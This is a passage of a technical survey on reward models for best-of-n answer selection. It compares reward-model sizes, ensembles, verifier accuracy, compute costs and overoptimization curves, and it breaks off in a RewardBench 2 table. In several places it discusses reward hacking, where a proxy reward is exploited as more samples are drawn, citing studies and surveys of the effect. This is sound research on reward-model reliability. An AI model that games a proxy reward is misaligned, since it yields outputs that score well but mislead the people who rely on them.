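Accuracy after selection is hard to interpret without three baselines. The accuracy of a single random sample is called pass@1. A majority vote returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. A perfect selector is right whenever at least one of the n samples is right, and its accuracy is called pass@n. The share of the available gain that a reward model captures is

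share = (accuracy after selection − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1).

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives all three baselines for a small model on GSM8K with 32 samples per problem. A random sample was right 20.9% of the time, a majority vote 45.5%, and a perfect selector 77.2%. Majority voting therefore captured 44% of the possible gain from random to perfect selection. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, capturing less than 1% of that gain.

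*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *R-PRM* (2025) both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate eight samples per problem, so we can combine their results to compare reward models of two sizes. We calculated the shares below from average accuracy on the four mathematics tests that appear in both papers.

| Selection method | Source | Share of available gain |
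|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | *R-PRM* | 37% |
| Majority vote | Zhang and colleagues | 36% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B process reward model | *R-PRM* | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B process reward model | *R-PRM* | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, 72B outcome reward model | Zhang and colleagues | 52% |

Majority voting captures almost the same share of the available gain in both papers, which suggests the comparison is reasonably fair even though their raw accuracies differ. The 72-billion-parameter reward model captured seven points more of that gain than the better 7-billion-parameter model. The two 7-billion-parameter models were 34 points apart, so training mattered far more than size here.

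We shouldn't expect even a very good reward model to capture 100%, because pass@n counts lucky answers as correct. A generator that guessed at random on four-option questions would have a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, and no reward model could recover those answers by checking the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues inspected solutions with correct final answers and found reasoning errors in a substantial proportion of them, especially on harder problems.

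### Qwen's 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter reward models

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models of both sizes in the same way. They labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. A 72-billion-parameter language model then checked the steps, and they kept only the solutions on which the two checks agreed about where the error was. A solution's score is the product of its step scores.

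The table shows average accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math generators of two sizes. The first two columns of results cover the same seven tests, and the last covers six tests, most of them harder.

| Selection method | 7B generator, n = 8 | 72B generator, n = 8 | 7B generator, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| 7B process reward model | 67.6 | 69.9 | 56.1 |
| 72B process reward model | 69.3 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
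| 72B outcome reward model | 68.9 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Perfect selector | 74.7 | 77.5 | 76.3 |

With the 7-billion-parameter generator and eight samples, the larger process reward model picked correct answers 1.7 points more often than the smaller one. The smaller model gained 1.4 points over majority voting and the larger one gained 3.1, out of a possible 8.5 with perfect selection. With the 72-billion-parameter generator, the larger reward model's advantage fell to 0.8 points, and the smaller one did slightly worse than majority voting. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that a 7-billion-parameter reward model has difficulty supervising a 72-billion-parameter generator.

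The results for each test suggest a narrower explanation, that a larger reward model may help mainly because it contains more scientific knowledge. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the smaller reward model scored 76.4, the larger one 82.3 and the majority vote 84.9. On the other six tests, each reward model averaged 68.8 and the majority vote 67.8. With this generator, the larger reward model's whole advantage over the smaller one therefore came from MMLU STEM, where both did worse than the majority vote. With the smaller generator, MMLU STEM and Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, account for more than four-fifths of the advantage.

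The 3.1-point advantage with 64 samples is less certain than it looks because two of the six tests are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. The larger reward model picked correct answers to three more of these 70 problems, which accounts for 1.4 of the 3.1 points. The outcome reward model's lead over the 72-billion-parameter process reward model comes entirely from picking correct answers to four more problems on the 30-problem competition.

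Better training data raised the score more than the tenfold increase in size did. Zhang and colleagues trained another process reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter base model on PRM800K, an existing set of human step labels. With the 7-billion-parameter generator and eight samples, it reached 64.9, versus 67.6 for the model trained on the filtered labels. None of the other process reward models they tested at 7 or 8 billion parameters beat the majority vote of 66.2. A 72-billion-parameter general chat model with no reward-model training reached 66.6 by comparing solutions in a knockout tournament.

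These scores may understate the benefit of the extra parameters. On solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model located the error 58% of the time and the smaller one 54%. Best-of-n tests don't measure this skill, because they count such solutions as correct. A reward model can even lose points by choosing a solution with sounder reasoning but a mistake in the last line.

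### Larger gains among very small models

The effect of size can be much larger among small models. *AgentV-RL* (2026) prompted Qwen3 models of three sizes to check solutions as agents, without training them to do so. When they picked from 32 solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.8% with 0.6 billion parameters, 64.8% with 1.7 billion and 73.8% with 4 billion. On a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, it was 43.9%, 46.5% and 54.5%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 5 points each time model size doubled, compared with about half a point for Qwen's process reward models with the 7-billion-parameter generator and eight samples. An untrained judge has to follow a complicated procedure as well as recognise a correct solution, and the smallest models may be failing at the procedure.

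*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) trained each verifier more than once, which few of these experiments do. Its two runs with 32-billion-parameter verifiers averaged 57.6%, 4.2 points above the average for its three runs with 7-billion-parameter verifiers. Both larger verifiers did better than all three smaller ones, but none of the six pairwise differences was statistically significant on its own. If size made no difference, the larger two would still rank first and second by chance 10% of the time. Training on geometry data had a much clearer effect, adding 10 to 11 points at either size.

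### When a stronger verifier helps

How much a verifier helps depends on how hard the problem is and which model wrote the solutions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model served as both generator and verifier on more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the solution. They measured the gain from verification as the accuracy of a randomly chosen accepted solution minus the accuracy of one chosen at random from all solutions.

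If a fraction p of the solutions to a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of the correct ones and a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

accuracy of accepted solutions = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more of the correct solutions when problems were easier, but were not consistently better at rejecting wrong ones. How often they rejected wrong solutions depended mainly on which model had written them. On mathematics, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

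If half of the solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, the formula gives an accuracy of 74% when the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, but only 52% when it rejects 17%. If 95% of the solutions are already correct, rejecting 68% of the wrong ones adds only 3 points.

Weak generators often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong generators tend to carry an early error through an otherwise coherent solution. Verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, verifiers had compared 39% of the correct solutions they rejected with their own wrong answer. A larger verifier should make fewer such mistakes, but only on problems it can solve.

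This helps explain why models that were better at solving problems were also better verifiers in some cases but not others. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard problems in the other two subjects, stronger models were hardly better verifiers.

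Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier. GPT-4o's advantage was smaller on very easy or very hard problems and when the generator was strong. In those cases both verifiers helped little, usually adding 10 points or less. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so this compares the verifiers by ability rather than parameter count. Still, the finding fits the Qwen results, in which a larger reward model's advantage halved when the generator was larger.

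A strong verifier can also partly make up for a weaker generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B before verification by GPT-4o and 2.5 points more accurate afterwards. Over whole datasets, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. These results are more favorable to large verifiers than the 2021 result on GSM8K, but the larger generator was still more accurate in most cases.

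### Using scores and votes together

Majority voting takes almost no extra compute once the samples exist, so a reward model is worth running only if it improves on the vote. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) tested the same verifier on solutions to AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, from generators of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring solution, did slightly worse than a majority vote when there were few samples and far worse when there were many. A weighted vote, which adds up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer, consistently beat the majority vote for every size of generator. A single wrong solution with a very high score can decide best-of-n selection, but it rarely decides a weighted vote.

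Several reward models together can also do better than one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used reward models of 8 billion to 72 billion parameters to select among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
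| Best single reward model | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Same model, five prompts | 93.2 | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Five most accurate reward models | 95.4 | 64.1 | 87.3 |

Here a reward model beat the majority vote by 7 to 11 points, much more than Qwen's process reward models did. Choosing the best of many reward models slightly inflates that margin. Running one reward model five times with different prompts made little difference or lowered accuracy, while combining five different reward models added more than 5 points on GPQA and MMLU Pro. Different models evidently make different mistakes, so a developer with several small reward models may gain more by combining them than by replacing them with one larger model. The developer would need some labelled problems to identify the five most accurate models.

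### When is a larger reward model worth the cost?

If every solution has T tokens, the generator has G parameters and the reward model has R, writing and scoring n solutions takes roughly

2 × T × n × (G + R)

arithmetic operations. This ignores the prompt, and it doesn't apply to generative judges, which also write text of their own. By this measure, adding a billion parameters to the reward model costs the same as adding a billion to the generator, while doubling n doubles the whole cost.

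In the Qwen experiments with eight samples, a 7-billion-parameter generator with a 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 69.3%. A 72-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.9% with the same amount of computation. A majority vote over the larger generator's answers, without a reward model, scored 70.2% with about 9% less computation. If computation were the only consideration, it would be better to use a larger generator than a larger reward model.

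This conclusion can change when time is taken into account. A generator writes one token at a time, whereas a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* that writing is slow largely because the hardware has to reload the generator's parameters for every token. When one user is waiting for an answer, a 72-billion-parameter reward model may therefore add much less delay than a 72-billion-parameter generator would.

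The time needed to score responses, compared with the time needed to generate them, varies greatly between experiments. In Zhang and He's personalisation experiments, scoring a response took a tiny fraction of the time needed to write it. But Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, needed about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to score 38,400 responses and only 6 to 12 minutes to generate them. Their reward model had 8 billion parameters, and their generators had between 2 and 9 billion. They generated responses in large batches with software designed for the purpose, which spreads the time spent loading parameters over many responses. On a busy server, a large reward model can therefore take more computing time than any other part of the system.

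The Qwen results allow a rough comparison between drawing more samples and using a larger reward model. Increasing n from 8 to 64 with the 7-billion-parameter process reward model takes about 1.4 times as much arithmetic as keeping n at 8 and using the 72-billion-parameter one. On OlympiadBench, more samples raised accuracy by 3.8 points and the larger reward model raised it by 0.5. On the GaoKao problems, more samples added 1.3 points and the larger reward model lowered accuracy by 0.2. On Minerva Math, however, accuracy fell by almost 9 points with 64 samples. Majority-vote accuracy also fell, by nearly 7 points, so the sampling or grading may have changed between the two experiments.

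More samples raise pass@n, but the reward model may not select the additional correct answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports that the gap between reward-model selection and perfect selection often widens as n grows. A developer can measure this gap by generating samples for a few hundred problems with known answers and comparing pass@n with the accuracy after selection. If the two are close, a larger reward model can improve accuracy by almost nothing, and the developer needs more samples or a better generator. If pass@n is far higher, as it was with 64 samples in the Qwen experiments, a better reward model could help, though the extra 65 billion parameters in those experiments closed only about 3 points of the 20-point gap.

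*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats the choice of generators, number of samples, number of verifier calls and acceptance thresholds as a single decision. Another option is to train the reward model on more varied data. When Hou and colleagues trained mathematics reward models on up to 11,000 questions, best-of-n accuracy rose almost linearly as they added questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to the old ones.

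To save computation, a developer can do without a separate reward model. Bondarenko and colleagues added a single linear layer to a 7-billion-parameter generator and trained it to predict whether the generator's solution was correct. The layer reuses the generator's stored computation, so scoring a solution takes little more work than reading a short question about it. On MATH-500, a vote weighted by these scores reached 72.7% with two samples and 78.2% with eight, compared with 70.0% and 77.5% for a plain majority vote. Weighting helped most with two samples, because a majority vote can't break a tie between two different answers.

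### Predicting the gain from the generator's answers

The generator's own samples can predict much of the variation in the gain from selection. Zhang and Li measured the gain from best-of-64 selection for 56 combinations of generator and subject, 40 in mathematics and 16 in programming. The generators came from three model families, and Zhang and Li had trained them further with six methods. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model chose the answers.

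The researchers predicted the gain from four statistics of the samples:

- how much the size of the majority varies from problem to problem
- how widely the answers to a typical problem are spread, measured by entropy
- how much the solutions vary in length
- how early the first correct solution appears

They fitted a linear formula to most of the combinations and tested it on groups left out of the fitting. The predicted and measured gains had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of this predictive power seems to come from the spread of answers. On the 50 combinations with complete data, average entropy alone reached 0.889, compared with 0.890 for the four statistics together. Single-sample accuracy predicted the gains poorly, with a correlation of −0.24.

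Entropy probably works because it limits what selection can do. If a generator gives the same answer 64 times, every reward model picks that answer, whatever its size. The fourth statistic requires known answers, and anyone who has them can also calculate pass@64 minus pass@1, the exact upper limit on the gain. This difference would be a natural baseline for the more complicated formula.

The generators ranked in nearly the same order by gain when a different reward model was used. Without refitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the gains from ArmoRM, another 8-billion-parameter reward model. Which generators benefit from selection therefore depends largely on the generators themselves, at least with reward models of this size. Zhang and Li didn't vary the reward model's size, so their formula can't predict how much a larger one would add.

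The method can help decide which combinations to score. In an earlier version that used 18 statistics, the five generators with the highest predicted gains improved by an average of 18 points, compared with 9 for five chosen at random. Fitting the formula required reward-model scores for about 19 combinations, so the method reduces total computation only if it avoids scoring more than about 19 others.

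The earlier version failed badly on an unfamiliar subject. When Zhang and Li fitted it without programming data and tested it on programming, the correlation was −0.56. Their measure of agreement compared only function names and arguments, so two programs could count as the same answer even if only one worked.

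## Does the advantage of larger reward models last as the number of samples grows?

The advantage of a larger reward model usually lasts, and in some experiments it grows with the number of samples because selection with small reward models stops improving sooner. With enough samples, the quality of the selected response can fall. Cobbe and colleagues saw this on grade-school mathematics after about 400 samples, although under the joint-normal formula the gain always rises with n.

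### A curve that rises and then falls

The usual starting point is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a gold reward model. Each proxy chose among n responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator, with n up to 60,000.

The researchers could reuse one pool of responses for every n. If a pool contains N responses ranked by proxy score from lowest to highest, the response at rank i has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected result of best-of-n selection for every n up to N.

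The average gold score of the selected response closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. R is the gain over a random sample, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β).

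The table shows the formula with made-up coefficients, α = 1 in both columns and β = 0.2 or 0.1.

| n | d | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.00 |

With β = 0.2, quality peaks near n = 1,400 at a gain of 1.25. Halving β doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves it to d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. No developer will draw that many, so in practice quality only rises with the smaller β. With β = 0.2, going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 lowers the gain by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, although it wastes a great deal of computation.

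Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than a close fit to results they had already seen. The proxy's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, but no simple formula they tried predicted it accurately.

The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" with 10 samples, a sentence about a tornado with 100 to 1,000, and a pothole with 30,000. The gold reward model also made a mistake here, scoring the pothole slightly above the sponge. The experiment measures how well a proxy reproduces the gold model's preferences, including such mistakes.

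### What a larger proxy changes

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, approximately in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. β fell as proxies grew, so the curves of larger proxies bent down less. Larger proxies also reached better gold scores overall. (In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β changed.)

Under the joint-normal formula, α, the initial slope of the curve, should rise with the proxy's accuracy. For n between 4 and 1,000, the expected maximum of n standard normal variables is about 1.3 × d, so the predicted gain is about 1.3 × r × d, where r is the correlation between score and quality. This is a straight line in d with α = 1.3r and β = 0, so any bend in the curve is a departure from the normal model.

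According to Gao and colleagues' formula, the larger proxy's lead at a given n is the difference in α times d plus the reduction in β times d². If it has both a higher α and a lower β, its lead grows without limit as n increases, but slowly, because d² is close to log n − 1. In the made-up example, where only β differs, the lead is 0.18 standard deviations at n = 16 and reaches 0.6 only at about n = 1,100, roughly 70 times as many samples.

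Changing the generator's size had a different effect. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection improved responses less because the larger model's responses were better to begin with. But quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was nearly the same. They had expected a stronger generator to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. They compared only two generators, so a trend could still appear over a wider range of sizes.

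With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The larger ones didn't need much less data than the smaller ones to get past this point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results. Beyond about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

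Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than training on more comparisons. Random guessing gives a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training once on 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after training four times on the same 2,000, and 0.655 after training once on 8,000. Only training on 8,000 comparisons clearly improved the selected responses.

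Gao and colleagues also suspected that a proxy's size and training data affect selection only through its loss on held-out pairs. If so, a small proxy trained on many comparisons and a large one trained on few would select equally well whenever their losses were equal. They compared losses with gold scores at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis holds, a developer could choose whichever is cheaper, more parameters or more labels. However, their setting favoured the hypothesis because the held-out pairs came from the same generator as the samples and the labels had no noise.

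### Why quality can fall

Random error in the scores is not enough to explain a fall. Suppose that a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with a proxy score of c, the average gold score is

c × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, responses with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1, and those with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. On average, half of any increase in the proxy score is noise. This noise slows the rise in quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

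They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Past a certain length, extra words stop helping, but the proxy's score keeps going up. They interpret β as the strength of this effect, and they take its decline with reward-model size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust.

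The training pairs contain almost no responses like those a proxy selects from 60,000 samples, even though the pairs and the samples came from the same generator. The selected response is usually one that only about one sample in 60,000 would outscore. The 90,000 training pairs contain 180,000 responses, of which about three would rank that high for their prompts.

This explanation is plausible, but the curve alone can't confirm it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce the fall, and Gui and colleagues found such a fall in simulations where errors varied more for bad responses than for good ones. A larger reward model might help in either case, by learning better rules for unusual responses or by making fewer extreme errors.

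Researchers also disagree about whether performance must eventually fall as n grows. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that performance inevitably improves and then declines for a broad class of selection methods. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a result that best-of-n overoptimizes at large n if the reward model's estimation error stays fixed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible curves: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement.

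The last paper also gives a simple example showing that an imperfect reward model need not make true quality fall as the number of samples grows. If a proxy's score is always the true quality plus the same constant, the scores are all wrong but still rank the samples perfectly, so more samples never do harm.

### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, and their largest proxy would be small today. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and focused on the number of comparisons. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, each with 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter generator.

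For each trained proxy, they recorded the gain at the n with the highest average gold score. This peak gain grew linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The fit was very close for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy (R² = 0.992) and almost as close for the 1.7-billion (0.989) and 4-billion (0.972) proxies.

Such growth is very slow. If the constant were zero, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak gain by 40%, and doubling the data to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

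The formula comes from a simplified theory in which the qualities of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed. If σ is their standard deviation and K is the allowed KL divergence, the expected gain can't exceed either of two limits:

σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The first limit applies because a small KL divergence keeps the choice close to a random sample. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a fraction p of them suit a given prompt. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, so at most one can choose the best of about 2pM responses. The expected maximum of that many normal variables grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of their number.

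Real reward models can apply what they have learned to new responses, which the theory treats as impossible unless p is taken to represent this ability. All 128 test prompts were absent from the training data, so the entire measured gain came from applying what the proxies had learned to new responses. The close fit suggests that the formula is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. Aouad and colleagues also checked the gold scores for four prompts and found that they were not quite normally distributed, with too few very high scores.

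The data can't distinguish the formula from close alternatives either. Each fit used only ten trained models. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990), and with noisy labels it fitted very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root of the logarithm fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted much worse in every case, so diminishing returns are a safer conclusion than the exact formula.

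The researchers used 300 comparisons per prompt in every dataset, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gain may have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less improvement.

The theory also gives a rule for choosing n. K should grow roughly as fast as log(pM), because a smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Since K is about log n − 1, the best n would grow at most in proportion to M. The rule doesn't give a specific number of samples, because the theory's lower bound has √M in place of M and p is unknown.

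The formula has no term for the number of parameters. Aouad and colleagues plotted the peak gains at each size and fitted a separate constant and slope to each, which tests whether the same kind of curve describes all three sizes but doesn't show how much a larger proxy adds or whether its peak comes later. They report no pairwise accuracy by size, plot full best-of-n curves only for the smallest proxy, and tested noisy labels only on the two smaller ones. They also used the gold scores on the test prompts to pick the best n, which a developer without a gold reward model can't do.

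### Mathematics reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

Reward models can be tested without a gold reward model by checking whether the answers they select are correct. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained process reward models from Llama models of three sizes on the same labelled steps. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned for mathematics generated the solutions, and each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the selected answer was correct, averaged over five repetitions. A single sample was correct 29.4% of the time on MATH-500 and 78.1% on GSM8K.

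| n | MATH-500, 1B | MATH-500, 3B | MATH-500, 8B | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 82.1 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| 16 | 37.0 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| 32 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| 64 | 36.3 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 89.5 |

The largest reward model's lead over the smallest grew with n on both tests, from 2.5 to 5.0 points on MATH-500 and from 3.9 to 5.5 on GSM8K. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts this pattern for a larger reward model with a lower β.

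On MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter model got slightly worse after 16 samples, while the other two kept improving. Zhang and colleagues call this severe reward hacking and put the drop at about 2%. Their results show a drop of only 0.7 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9 across repetitions, so it is safer to say that the small model stopped improving. They suggest that the problem was milder on GSM8K because its easier problems produce fewer wrong solutions that could mislead the model.

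Increasing the reward model from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters made no clear difference on MATH-500 but added 4.1 points on GSM8K at n = 64. The 8-billion model may have been handicapped because it started from a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, whereas the 1-billion and 3-billion models started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2. The comparison between the two smaller models is therefore cleaner. As n increased, the 3-billion model's lead over the 1-billion model grew from 3.3 to 5.6 points on MATH-500 but stayed at about 1.5 on GSM8K.

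Accuracy doesn't always keep rising with n, even with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models of this size on one model's solutions, then used them to select among solutions by a stronger model that solved 66.2% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. With one reward model, accuracy was 70.5% at n = 16 and 70.4% at n = 64. With versions trained using two other labelling methods, it fell by about a point over the same range. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such a reward model gives a low score to any step from which the weaker model couldn't finish the problem, even when a stronger one could.

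An outcome reward model of the same size did worse with another unfamiliar generator. Accuracy on GSM8K was 88.2% with a single sample, rose to 89.1% with 8, and fell to 88.1% with 64. At this size, whether more samples helped depended on how the reward model was trained and how well that training matched the generator.

### A larger reward model with a smaller best n

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that larger reward models can make use of more samples. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) used four reward models to choose among 2 to 256 responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the results on 500 prompts. With the smaller of two generators, the win rate peaked at n = 64 for the 410-million-parameter reward model and at n = 8 for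 the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

The larger model was also more accurate on Anthropic's test pairs. With ordinary training, it scored 68.4% and the smaller one 58.9%. Qin and colleagues propose a version of the training that pushes the two scores in a pair further apart. This narrowed the gap, with the larger model scoring 68.7% and the smaller one 65.2%.

A reward model can peak at a smaller n and still reach a higher gain. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the position of the peak depends on α/β and its height on α²/β. A reward model with α = 1.2 and β = 0.3 would peak near n = 150 with a gain of 1.2, while one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.17 would peak near n = 690 with a gain of 0.94. Even at n = 690, the first model's gain would be larger. A small best n may simply mean that the reward model can select good responses from few samples.

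The peak is also hard to locate because the curve is nearly flat around it. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is 1.20 at n = 150 and peaks at 1.25 at n = 1,400. On 500 prompts, a win rate of 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily move the apparent peak by several doublings of n. Qin and colleagues describe the win rates after the peak as level or slightly lower, which is consistent with a nearly flat curve.

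Their other results show no consistent trend with size. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model from a different family than the other three, kept improving as n grew and was more accurate on Anthropic's pairs than the 2.8-billion-parameter model. With a generator of 6.9 billion parameters, the 410-million-parameter reward model improved steadily, while the rest improved less evenly. Qin and colleagues conclude that the best n is not proportional to size and that developers should look for it separately for each reward model.

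### Several reward models instead of a larger one

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which can cancel errors that the models don't share. Using an ensemble is an alternative to using a larger model, because five models with 2 billion parameters each take about as much compute to run as one with 10 billion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles with single reward models built on two generations of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

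The ensembles were only 0.3 to 1.1 points more accurate than the single model on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Across these pairs and three other benchmarks, they beat the single model in 14 of 16 comparisons. With 40,000 training examples, replacing the first-generation Gemma with the second raised held-out accuracy by 5.7 points without an ensemble.

Such small gains suggest the members mostly make the same mistakes. In the joint-normal model, averaging five reward models with 70% accuracy each and unrelated errors would give 82% accuracy. Label noise hides part of any real improvement, but it probably wouldn't hide most of a 12-point gain. The five reward models that added more than 5 points on GPQA and MMLU Pro were different models with different training, which made their errors more varied and so more likely to cancel.

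Average accuracy may understate how much an ensemble helps best-of-n selection. If one member scores a bad response far too highly, the other members' scores can offset the error, and such responses matter more as n grows. Qin and colleagues cite earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. If all the members have learned to favour long answers, they will all score a long, bad answer too highly.

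Changing how a single reward model learns can also help, without the need for an ensemble. Duan and colleagues replaced the usual scalar head with one that builds the score from a few non-negative factors, which reduces the influence of features such as length. With 40,000 training examples and the older Gemma model, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2%, against 69.9% for the ensemble. In their best-of-n tests, the ordinary reward model was overoptimized as the KL divergence increased, while the modified model's choices continued to agree with the gold reward. Both used the same base model.

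## Do benchmark scores predict which reward model selects best?

Benchmark scores separate good reward models from bad ones fairly well, but they are a weak guide to which of two similar ones will select better responses. Studies have tested this by correlating reward models' benchmark scores with their best-of-n results, using one data point per model. The largest, which covered 113 reward models, found a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. Another found a rank correlation of only 0.26, but it compared six reward models.

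### RewardBench 2 and 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test with their own benchmark, RewardBench 2. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and the team checked that none overlapped with 20 widely used tests of language models. The wrong responses have a different kind of flaw in each domain.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses |
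|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them planted |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong answer |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request the model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several correct ones |

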